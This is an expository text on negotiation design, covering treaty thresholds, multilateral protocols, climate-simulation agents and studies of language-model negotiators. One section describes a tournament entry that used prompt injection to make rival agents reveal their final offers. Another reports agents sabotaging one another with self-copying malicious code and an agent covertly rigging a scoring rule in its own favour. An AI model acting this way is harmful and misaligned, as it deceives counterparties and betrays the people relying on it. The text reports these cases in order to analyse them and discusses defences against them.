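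Now suppose any of the parties can form a group and an outside party enforces whatever is best for the group as a whole. In a group of *k* members, each cut is worth *k* to the group and costs 5.5, so the group cuts only if it has at least six members.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total | Who would change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | An outsider gains 0.5 by joining |
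| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 27 | Nobody |
| 7 | 1.5 | 7 | 31.5 | A member gains 4.5 by leaving |
| 10 | 4.5 | – | 45 | A member gains 4.5 by leaving |

A group of six is stable because if any member left, the others would stop cutting and that member would get 0 instead of 0.5. Larger groups are unstable because the others would keep cutting if one member left, so that member would save 5.5 and lose only 1. Groups of four or fewer cut nothing, and they are also stable because one more member wouldn't change that.

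The stable group of six achieves 60% of the possible gain, but its members make all the cuts and receive only 3 of the 27 units gained. They could pay an outsider to cut too, because its cut would bring them 6 units in total and leave the outsider 4.5 worse off after counting its own benefit. But parties that expect to be paid have less reason to join without payment.

### How many signatures a treaty should need

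A treaty that takes effect only if all ten parties sign it prevents free riding. If one party refuses, nobody cuts, and that party gets 0 instead of 4.5. Signing carries no risk, because a party has to cut only if the other nine do. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, as long as somebody enforces the treaty after it takes effect. But a single refusal, even a foolish one, reduces the total from 45 to 0.

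With a lower threshold, the treaty can take effect even if some parties refuse to sign. If it needs *m* signatures, with *m* between 6 and 10, there is an equilibrium in which exactly *m* parties sign. Each signer gets *m* − 5.5, each outsider gets *m*, and the total is 4.5*m*. The last three columns of the table show the average total if each party has a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of refusing whatever the terms, assuming that refusals are independent and that willing outsiders sign when the treaty would otherwise have too few signatures.

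| Signatures needed | Signer gets | Outsider gets | Total if in force | 5% refuse | 10% refuse | 20% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | – | 45 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 9 | 40.5 | 37.0 | 29.8 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 8 | 36 | 35.6 | 33.5 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 7 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 27 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.1 |

With a 5% chance of refusal, the unanimous treaty does slightly worse on average than the group of six. At that rate the best threshold is 9, and it falls to 8 and then 7 as refusals become more likely.

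These figures overstate how well the lower thresholds work, because they assume that the parties can agree on who stays out. Under a threshold of nine, the party that stays out gets 9 and the others get 3.5 each, so every party would like to be the one that stays out. If all ten decide simultaneously and nobody has a special role, each signs with probability 87.5% in equilibrium. The treaty then takes effect only 64% of the time, and the average total is 27 instead of 40.5. If they decide one after another, the first party can refuse and leave the other nine to sign, so the parties again compete to commit first.

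The unanimous treaty has a different weakness. If one party refuses to sign, the other nine would gain by negotiating another treaty without the holdout. If six of them form a stable group, the holdout gets 6, more than the 4.5 it would have got by signing. A party that expects a second treaty should therefore refuse the first. Grim trigger has the same problem, because everyone gains by abandoning the punishment.

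A designer can also vary how much the treaty demands. *Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) describes a choice between a small club of countries that makes large emissions cuts and a wider club with a lower carbon tax.

### Taking turns around a table

In the usual protocol for automated negotiation among three or more agents, everyone has to agree. Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues (2017), in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, call it the stacked alternating offers protocol. It works as follows:

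1. The agents take turns in a fixed order. One of them makes an offer that all the others see.
2. The next agent accepts the offer, replaces it with one of its own, or walks away.
3. The agents have a deal once all the others have accepted the latest offer. If anyone walks away or time runs out, there is no deal for anybody.

Suppose agent 1 makes an offer and agent 2 replaces it with another. If agents 3 and 1 then accept agent 2's offer, the talks end with that deal. Agent 3 never had a chance to respond to the original offer, which it might have preferred.

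Aydoğan and colleagues also tested the alternating multiple offers protocol, which avoids this. Every agent makes an offer, and then all of them vote on each offer. The test used 600 negotiations under each protocol, with three agents that lowered their demands over time. The stacked protocol gave a higher total utility in all ten scenarios, by 0.06 to 0.35 out of a possible 3.

Voting slowed the alternative protocol, though, to about 3,000 rounds in three minutes, compared with about 15,000 under the stacked protocol. The agents therefore had fewer chances to find a good deal before lowering their demands. A deadline measured in rounds would have made the comparison fairer for agents that don't need to hurry.

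Neither protocol determines which deal the agents should expect. Rubinstein's argument that bargaining between two agents has a single equilibrium doesn't extend to three. The economist Avner Shaked showed why, using a protocol similar to the stacked one. Suppose three agents with discount factors of 0.9 expect some division of 60, and one of them proposes a different division. At least one of the other two would get 30 or less from it. That agent refuses if it expects to get the whole 60 in the next round, which is worth 54 now. The same kind of reward for refusing deters anyone from departing from that plan. Any division, even a very uneven one, can therefore be a subgame perfect equilibrium, so the agents need a bargaining solution or some other shared expectation to select one.

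### MiCRO with several opponents

MiCRO, the strategy that concedes only in return for concessions, needs a new rule when it has more than one opponent. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* considers three options: comparing the number of different offers MiCRO has made with the highest, average or lowest number made by its opponents. With the highest, two MiCRO agents will keep conceding in reply to each other while a stubborn third agent concedes nothing, and they may end up proposing the third agent's favourite outcome. The average has a similar weakness. The new version therefore uses the lowest number, so it waits for the opponent that has conceded least.

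Negotiations can deadlock when agents wait for whichever has made the fewest different offers. Suppose agents 1 and 3 have each made five different offers and agent 2 has made four. Agent 1 is waiting for agent 2, so it repeats an old offer. Agent 2 prefers that offer to the next one on its own list and accepts it. Agent 3 refuses and, because it is also waiting for agent 2, repeats an old offer too. Nobody has made a new offer, so the same thing can happen again until time runs out. Counting an acceptance as a concession solves this, because it raises agent 2's count to five and lets the others make new offers.

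The test compared this version with the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 negotiation competitions in ten three-party scenarios from 2015. It covered every combination of three agents, including those with more than one copy of the same agent.

| Agent | Average utility | Average when there was a deal | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
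| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent is small enough to be due to chance. The better evidence for MiCRO is that three agents using it are in equilibrium. Each averages 0.837, and an agent that switched to one of the other strategies would get at most 0.759. Three PonPoko agents are also in equilibrium, though only barely, and they average 0.746.

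Mixing MiCRO and PonPoko works badly. When two MiCRO agents met one PonPoko, the MiCRO agents averaged 0.631 and PonPoko 0.615. An agent facing one of each would have done better with any of the other three strategies than with MiCRO, and best with AgreeableAgent. The likely reason is that the rule that protects MiCRO from exploitation also lets the agent that concedes least set the pace, so one agent that hardly concedes holds up two others that would readily concede to each other.

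### Climate talks between learning agents

Climate negotiations combine free riding, differing interests and the lack of a central authority. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) study them with RICE-N, a simulation of the world's economy and climate. It builds on William Nordhaus and Zili Yang's RICE model, which divides the world into regions. In RICE-N, each region is a learning agent that decides on saving, trade and emissions to raise its own reward. Each step of the simulation represents five years and can begin with a negotiation.

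In Bilateral Negotiation, the simpler of the two protocols, each region sends every other region an offer that states how far it will cut its own emissions and how far it wants the other to cut. The other region accepts or rejects the offer. Each region must then cut at least as much as the most demanding deal it has accepted requires.

The other protocol, Basic Club, came from an entry in a competition that the project ran. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, describe these steps:

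1. Each region proposes a level of emission cuts.
2. Each region accepts or rejects the proposals and must then meet the highest level it accepted. Regions committed to the same level form a club.
3. Club members must put a minimum tariff on goods from regions that cut less. For example, members at level 9 must charge a region at level 7 a tariff of at least 3. Goods from regions that cut as much as the club or more face a maximum tariff instead.
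4. The regions make their remaining choices, the model simulates five years, and the process repeats.

Tariffs give regions a reason to join without requiring every region to sign. In the ten-party example, a party gains 4.5 by staying outside a group that is already cutting, so a tariff that costs it more than 4.5 would make joining worthwhile.

In Wozny and colleagues' simulations, the temperature rose by 4.43°C over a century without negotiation and by 2.09°C with Basic Club. When regions could accept a level and then ignore it, the rise was 3.20°C, so the option to defect removed nearly half of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that both protocols greatly reduced warming with a small drop in production, and that they spread the cost of cutting emissions more equitably. In the version of Basic Club with defection, though, regions with carbon-intensive economies still paid far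 more, and regions with less advanced technology also tended to pay more.

The tariffs probably did not produce the result in the competition entry. Wozny and colleagues report that RICE-N's tariffs did not affect the regions' rewards as expected, and they did not test whether clubs survive when a major member leaves. The rule for commitments may explain part of the improvement. A region that accepted half of the proposals at random would often end up with a demanding target, because it must meet the highest level it accepts. Low warming therefore doesn't prove that the agents had learned to cooperate out of self-interest.

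### Making each cut conditional

Another entry, *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation* (Qin, Zhang and Pang, 2023), has regions form groups, negotiate within them, and then negotiate between groups, with the membership changing over time. This reduces the number of parties in each negotiation, but a group whose members agree can still free ride on other groups.

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) addresses free riding more directly. It attributes the weak results of the 2015 Paris Agreement partly to pledges that don't depend on what other countries do. Under its protocol, each country submits several offers, usually no more than four, to cut emissions by a given amount if the others meet a stated condition. The protocol finds the largest cuts that satisfy every country's conditions and makes them binding.

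The ten-party example shows how this can ease the trade-off between a strict threshold and a lenient one. Suppose the costs and benefits of a partial cut are proportional to its size. Each party commits to cut in full if all nine others do, and to make 45% of the cut if at least eight others do the same. If everyone takes part, each gets 4.5. If one party refuses, the other nine cut by 45%. The holdout then gets 9 × 0.45 = 4.05, less than the 4.5 it would have got by joining, and the nine still get about 1.6 each. One refusal reduces the total from 45 to about 18, whereas under the unanimous treaty it would fall to 0. Further commitments of this kind could prepare for a second refusal.

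The commitments have to be binding before anyone refuses, because after one country refuses, the remaining nine would prefer to cut in full and get 3.5 each. Under the proposal, each country could pass a law that states its offers and conditions and requires it to carry out those offers once other countries' laws meet the conditions. The idea comes from the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement between American states about presidential elections that takes effect only when enough states have joined.

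### Penalties that put agents off signing

In RICE-N's standard protocols, a region can't break a commitment it has accepted. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) made compliance optional in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*. Their simulation has four identical agents and runs from 2016 to 2085. Each year the agents exchange promises and requests about methane emissions, accept or reject them, and then act. An agent receives a penalty if it does less than the most demanding commitment it accepted.

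The table shows results with medium climate damage. The joint cost combines damage and the cost of climate policy but excludes penalties. Each range covers three runs.

| Penalty | Joint cost | Peak warming (°C) | Average commitment accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2–89.5 | 1.54–1.56 | – |
| Low | 85.1–85.9 | 1.47–1.48 | 0.11–0.68 |
| Medium | 85.3–85.6 | 1.47 | 0.19–0.83 |
| High | 85.7–88.5 | 1.47–1.48 | 0–0.32 |

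Without a penalty, the agents did worse than under a fixed plan of equal effort, which had a joint cost of 87.1. With a low penalty, they did better than that plan, although they broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. They broke none under the medium and high penalties, but under the high penalty they avoided ambitious commitments, and the joint cost rose in at least one run.

Agents that learn by trial and error will break some commitments while they are learning, so they may learn not to sign when the penalty is high, even though in theory a larger penalty should not deter an agent that intends to comply. The harm was limited to costs, since peak warming was about the same under all three penalties. Some agents under the high penalty accepted no commitments at all, so it is hard to tell how much of the lower warming came from the agreements.

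### Simulated regions and real states

These experiments can show that a set of rules fails even among simple agents, but they can't predict what states would do. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present theirs as a proof of concept. Their agents have identical costs and damages, whereas real countries differ in income, exposure to climate change and bargaining power. The Paris Agreement also relies on public pledges, reputation and reciprocity, and has no central body to impose penalties.

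*Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024), which trained agents with economic or environmental priorities, acknowledges that its learning algorithm and settings were arbitrary choices that directly affect the simulated outcomes. Learning agents can also repeat the same simulated century many times and adjust to what went wrong, whereas governments can't, and they may change their minds about a treaty after an election.

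A simulated region also has no interests beyond the reward its designers gave it. In CSIS's *Power and Planet*, an exercise by a Washington think tank in which human teams played groups of countries, one team had an hour to set up a climate club of rich countries. The team playing emerging markets objected before the club had formed, because it wanted the rich countries to take account of their past emissions and to provide money and technology. An agent whose reward covers only its future costs has no reason to bring up past emissions, so a simulation could show a club succeeding on terms that real countries would reject as unfair.

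## How language-model agents negotiate

Language-model agents often depart from the rational behaviour that bargaining theory assumes. In CoopEval, some signed contracts that left them worse off than mutual defection would have, and in CT-Bench, agents misjudged how much a plain-language agreement covered. *Agentic markets* points out that these agents don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies and that their results depend heavily on their instructions and surroundings. A designer needs to know which mistakes these agents make before choosing rules to correct them.

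### A tournament of instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) describes the largest negotiation competition between language-model agents so far. The researchers modelled it on the 1980s tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod pitted programs against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the new competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for the agents, which held 180,098 negotiations.

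The final round covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In the sale of the chair, one side's gain is the other's loss. The two contracts had several terms, so both agents could gain if each gave way on the terms that mattered less to it. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, and no meeting affected a later one. The researchers used four measures:

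- **Value claimed:** how much the agent got for itself.
- **Value created:** how much the two agents got in total.
- **Subjective value:** how satisfied the other agent said it was afterwards.
- **Speed:** how many turns the talks took.

Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and separately for dominance, so a set could score high on both. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pushing for one's own.

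### Why warm agents did well

Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warm agents claimed and created more value and left their partners more satisfied, mainly because they reached agreement more often. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the contract negotiations and created no more value. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but were also more likely to end up without one.

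Suppose a firm agent in the price example takes 40 of the 60 whenever it gets a deal, and a warm one settles for 28. If the warm agent reaches a deal 95% of the time, it averages 26.6. The firm agent has to reach a deal more than 66.5% of the time to do better. At 60%, it averages 24, and its partners average 12, compared with 30.4 for the warm agent's partners.

A press release about the study (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes two contrasting entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, whatever others thought of it. Other agents routinely walked away, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use everything it had learned to get as much as it could. It did well at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and leaving its partners satisfied.

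A rational agent wouldn't refuse a good price because the other side was rude. Part of the warmth effect could still be rational, because warm agents asked more questions, and the answers can reveal which terms matter to each side. But warmth also raised the rate of agreement when price was the only term, so the questions can't be the whole explanation. Albayaydh and Zhao point to training as another possible cause. Human feedback tends to reward agreeable answers, so a language model trained on it may give way to its partner even when the offer doesn't justify it.

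The tournament can't prove that warmth caused the success, because entrants wrote their own instructions and those who chose a warm style may also have been better negotiators. The satisfaction scores came from the agents. In a check, these scores had a correlation of 0.576 with human ratings, so they account for about a third of the variation in those ratings.

### Messages that carry instructions

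A language model receives its owner's instructions and its opponent's messages as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection attacks exploit this confusion. One entry, "Inject+Voss", sent messages that looked like technical instructions and led opponents to list the offers they planned to make, including their final offer. When an opponent then proposed anything worse than what it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss.

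In the price example, a seller that learns the buyer would pay at most 100 can hold out for 99. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for its opponents' satisfaction. This lowered its overall ranking because the competition also scored satisfaction. In an ordinary market, the agent would face no such penalty unless its victims could warn others or refuse to deal with it again.

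A protocol can block much of this by passing on only structured offers. A seller that can send only a price has nowhere to put an instruction. But the agents also can't explain what they want, which matters more for an employment contract than for a chair. A separate field for ranking the terms could still let them find good trades without free text.

An owner can also hide the true limit from the language model. A buyer, for example, could tell its agent to aim for a price of 70, while an ordinary program that knows the true limit blocks any deal above 100. An opponent that tricks the agent into revealing everything it knows then learns only the target. But the agent may turn down an offer of 90, which the buyer would have accepted, unless the program raises the target as the deadline approaches.

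The competition's overall winner, NegoMate, used secrecy in a less hostile way. According to the press release, it worked through its aims, the importance of each issue and its walkaway point before each of nearly 400 negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues describe what appears to be the same agent, which hid this analysis from its opponents. It created more value than 99% of entries and had the second-highest satisfaction score, so an agent can guard its private information without spoiling the talks. The researchers caution that they didn't test such tactics systematically, so a few successful entries can't show how well the tactics work in general.

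### Stronger models got better prices

Entrants in the tournament supplied instructions, so it shows little about how much the underlying model matters. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco told its model Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system, without a set negotiation protocol or further contact with the employees. The system picked the next agent to act at random, so speed was no advantage.

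Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

In the mixed runs, participants closed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when the seller's agent was Opus rather than Haiku. Using all four runs, Anthropic estimates that Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. If these two effects are additive, an item costs $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. The median price was $12.

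A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 in one run and $38 in another. In the $65 sale, Opus suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. Opus also opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and sold it for $35. People on eBay also tend to split the difference between the last two offers. If language models do too, part of Opus's advantage may come from its higher opening prices.

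In Rubinstein's theory, the price depends on the agents' costs, values, patience and order of moves. Here the price changed because a different model negotiated, even though the owners and their goods stayed the same.

#### Losses that people didn't notice

The participants saw the results of all four runs before Anthropic told them which models they had. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Some deals could still have been unfair, because ratings of deals that favour opposite sides cancel out in the average.

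A better test is how people ranked the whole bundle of goods they ended up with. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku one. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Prices differed by only a few dollars per item, and people probably cared more about which items they got. Because people showed no clear preference for the stronger agent's results, a market can't rely on dissatisfied customers to abandon a weak agent.

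The experiment doesn't show whether stronger models make the market as a whole better off. A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The extra deals that agents using Opus closed might be new trades, or trades that agents using Haiku would otherwise have made.

### Why ruthlessness gained so little

Some participants in Project Deal asked Claude to bargain hard, including one who told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for those higher asking prices, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either.

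Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. An agent then went to a trading floor to swap the book for a better one. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

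Clubic, a French technology site, reports figures for the experiment, which had 201 participants. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. By a measure based on Claude's ranking of the books, ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, while agents using Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those using Haiku.

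This is consistent with the tournament, where the ruthless agent did badly, because ruthlessness helps an agent only if the better terms outweigh the lost deals. In the earlier calculation, the firm agent does worse than the warm agent if it gets a deal 60% of the time, averaging 24 against 26.6, but better if it gets one 70% of the time, averaging 28.

Failed negotiations also had different consequences in the two settings. An agent in the tournament got nothing if a negotiation failed, while one on a trading floor could look for another partner, so driving one away probably did less harm there. The agents' instructions differed too. "The Art of the Deal" used tactics that made others leave, whereas a ruthless book trader may only have turned down swaps that didn't suit its owner. In the tournament, dominant agents claimed more in price negotiations, even counting those that failed. Both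 studies are consistent with a small benefit from firmness, which an agent loses if its partners walk away too often.

#### Agents that don't know what their owners want

Bargaining theory takes an agent's utility as given, but in the book exchange each agent had to guess its owner's preferences. Participants ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on the order of 61% of pairs. That is only about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, and random guessing would get half of them right, though Anthropic considers the result surprisingly good for a five-minute chat.

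An agent can therefore negotiate well and still get its owner the wrong book. The scores for ruthlessness and model strength are based on Claude's ranking, so they measure how well an agent got what it predicted its owner wanted. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants, rather than because they traded badly. In a clearer case from Project Deal, an agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had.

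No rule for exchanging offers can correct this kind of mistake, because the offers look sensible. A longer interview would help, as would having the owner confirm the deal.

### Structured offers and automatic checks

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether rules can make up for some of these weaknesses. They added negotiation rules to the messages agents exchange through Google's A2A standard. Each message must be an offer, an acceptance or a refusal, with the terms in fixed fields. An acceptance must state which offer it accepts, and no agent can change the deadline once the task has begun. In auctions, each bidder sends a coded fingerprint of its bid before revealing the bid itself, so it can't change the number in between.

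A separate program can check each message before the other agent sees it. The program returns any message that breaks a rule to the sender and adds a note to suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one. It still delivers these offers because ordinary haggling consists of such concessions.

In the main test, two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, while agent 2 has the opposite values. If each agent gets all of the good it prefers, their combined value is 400. If they split both goods evenly, it is 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows the results for two models from Meta, with 30 negotiations in each row. The last two columns cover only negotiations that the software recorded as agreements.

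| Model | Rules | Agreement | Average share of the maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after a check) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured offers | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured offers with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
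| Llama 4 Scout | Structured offers | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured offers with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

With structured offers, the agents reached agreement in every trial, even without the checks. The improvement is small, though, because Llama 4 Scout failed only twice in free conversation. The software counted three failures for Llama 3.1, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that two of these negotiations had ended in agreement, in wording the software didn't recognize. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate with structured offers could still be as high as about 10%.

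The software's mistakes show why structure is useful. A program that carries out a deal must be able to determine whether the agents have agreed and on what terms. One agent wrote "ACCEPT" underneath its own counteroffer, so it was unclear whether there was a deal or which terms applied. A protocol that requires each acceptance to refer to a particular offer from the other side prevents this.

The agents were much better at reaching a deal than at finding a good one. If all the test cases resembled the basic one, Llama 3.1 hardly improved on an even split in free conversation. Llama 4 Scout did best with structured offers, but its score of 83.5% is only a third of the way from an even split to the best possible deal. The checks didn't clearly raise the average for either model, which is to be expected because an even split breaks no rule. They did make Llama 3.1's results more consistent,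 but the difference in consistency for Llama 4 Scout could easily be chance.

#### The same auction with two models

In the auction test described earlier, Llama 4 Scout always bid its true value and Llama 3.1 almost never did, but both won every time. The winner's value was 90 and the second-highest was 65, so any bid above 65 won the good at a price of 65. Llama 3.1's bids ranged from 75 to 100, so its errors did not change what it paid.

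Against a closer rival, the same bidding errors could have made the model lose a worthwhile purchase or overpay. A truthful mechanism makes honest bidding the best strategy, but a model may still bid differently. Albayaydh and Zhao add that the models would look identical to someone who checked only who won. A company could therefore change how its agent bids by replacing the underlying model, without anyone noticing.

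#### A failed test with three agents

Three agents also had to divide five tasks, each knowing only its own costs. They succeeded in one of 24 attempts. All three had to accept the same assignment within six rounds, so disagreement over one task was enough to prevent a deal.

We can learn little from this about whether rules help with three parties. Because of a programming error, the free-conversation version used the same strict message format as the structured ones, and the researchers ran out of computing quota before they could test the others. They also had no transcripts to show what went wrong. They suspect the task was too hard for a small model and suggest letting a majority decide, which would allow agents to make deals at the expense of those left out.

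### Learning an opponent's habits

Agents for companies that trade regularly will negotiate with the same opponents many times. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash play a buyer-seller game 20 times in a row, with access to the earlier games. In most pairings, an agent's average reward was no higher in the last five games than in the first five.

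They also tested seven styles of instruction, including cunning, desperate, fair-minded and fully rational. No style was best against all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that no strategy can be best against every possible opponent. To take an extreme example, a buyer might accept a high price only after hearing one particular phrase, which no seller could know in advance.

Their remedy builds on fictitious play, a method from game theory. An agent records its opponent's past actions, assumes the opponent will behave the same way on average, and picks its best reply. Suppose the seller in the price example believes from past sales that the buyer would pay 80 in 60% of cases and only 60 in the rest. Asking 80 brings an expected gain of 0.6 × 40 = 24, while asking 60 brings a certain 20, so the seller asks 80. Adding a little random noise to the choice makes the seller harder to predict.

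With free text, an agent can't count how often its opponent has made the same move, because the exact wording rarely recurs. Liu and colleagues replace the two steps as follows:

1. A language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and then plays the opponent's part. Where it is unsure, it predicts a reply that favours the agent, which encourages the agent to try new approaches.
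2. The agent thinks up several different strategies and writes a message for each. It plays out the rest of the negotiation against the simulated opponent and sends the message that led to the best result.

They report significant gains over repeated play in the buyer-seller game and in a game of exchanging resources. The method doesn't require any retraining.

Fictitious play with noise also has a mathematical guarantee in simple games. Over *T* rounds, the agent's total shortfall compared with the best single strategy in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of *T*, so the limit on its average shortfall halves when the number of rounds quadruples. But this comparison takes the opponent's past behaviour as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to anything the partner has done, so fictitious play leads to defection even against a partner that would have kept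 cooperating.

Opponent simulation is a way to get better terms rather than to sustain cooperation. A simulation that ends with the current negotiation leaves out what the opponent will do in the next one. An opponent that knows about the method could also refuse reasonable offers early to teach the agent to ask for less. Every simulated negotiation takes computing power, so the side that can pay for more of it may get the better price.

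### Agents that invent their own rules

Inc. Russia describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which several agents worked on the same task with conflicting instructions and no protocol for settling disputes. The agents came to treat each other as obstacles, and some escalated to sabotage, including malicious code that copied itself. Agents using the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly settled disputes by force, while those using the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of cases.

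Some agents created their own protocol, in which three of them agreed to hold a tournament and promised in advance that the losers would give way. In several cases, however, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a scoring method that looked neutral to the others but gave it an advantage, and took care that they wouldn't see the proposal as manipulation.

This is the same dispute over which fairness rule to use, but only one side knows about it. The more capable models were better at settling conflicts, and some used that ability to get terms that favored themselves. A marketplace can prevent this particular tactic by fixing the scoring rule before the agents know which of them it will favor.

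Another problem with the tournaments was that an agent agreeing to give way if it lost was also agreeing to abandon its user's request. The other agents could not know whether it had the authority to do that.

### Authority to make a deal

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to Clubic, the company wants to know how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side, when an agent should check with its user, and how wary it should be of the agent it is dealing with. The Insider lists refunds, customer service disputes and employment terms among the possible uses. Anthropic declined to comment. Both accounts rely on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

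One option under consideration is a document, signed by the user, that states what the agent may do. A protocol could check the document before a deal takes effect, so that the seller wouldn't find out afterwards that the buyer's agent had exceeded its powers. Clubic compares the document to the mandate in French civil law, under which a representative can't act beyond the powers the client has given. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, so the comparison doesn't settle who is liable if the agent exceeds its powers.

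An agent's mandate shouldn't reveal too much to the other side. If a seller can read that the buyer's agent may spend up to 100, it can ask for 100. It would be safer to show the seller only a signed confirmation that the agent has authority for the proposed deal. The full mandate can stay with the buyer or with a service that both sides trust.

Checking with users also takes up some of the time they hoped to save by delegating the negotiation. An agent could reasonably ask only when a mistake would be expensive or when it is unsure what the user wants. The snowboard's owner could have prevented a pointless purchase with one word, but few people would want to approve every offer for a bag of ping-pong balls.

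### Which failures rules can repair

An automatic check can catch failures that are visible in the messages, such as an acceptance that refers to no offer, a bid that changes after the deadline, or a deal beyond the agent's mandate. It can't tell whether a bid matches the bidder's true value, because only the bidder's side knows that value. It also can't detect that an agent has misunderstood what its owner wants, or has settled for an even split when a better trade exists.

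Testing the agent beforehand is a more promising way to address these failures. A marketplace could put each agent through practice auctions and contracts with known values, and repeat the tests whenever its developer changes the model. Such tests would have revealed the difference between the two Llama models, which was not visible in the auction results. They would not show whether the agent has the right information about its owner's preferences, so the owner would still have to check that.

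Unequal strength between agents is harder to deal with. Clubic reports that OpenAI limits its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, to certain paying subscribers, and that Meta charges people who go beyond a free allowance. Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, sees agents as an opportunity for people who could never have afforded a professional negotiator. She also warns that if wealthy people get the best agents first, those agents could reinforce their owners' existing advantages.

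A protocol can reduce a stronger model's advantage by leaving less room for skill. When both sides report a limit and the protocol sets the price halfway between the two, an agent gains nothing by being more persuasive. A stronger model may still be better at judging how far to misstate its limit, but it can't win by opening high and holding out. Such misstatements would still prevent some sales that would benefit both sides.

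A marketplace could also supply the same model to both sides so that neither has a better negotiator, though one side might still give its agent better information. But both sides of every deal would then depend on a single company. France's competition authority reported in July that several companies feared agents might collude if they negotiated prices with each other, and it called for open standards so that no dominant company could set the rules alone.
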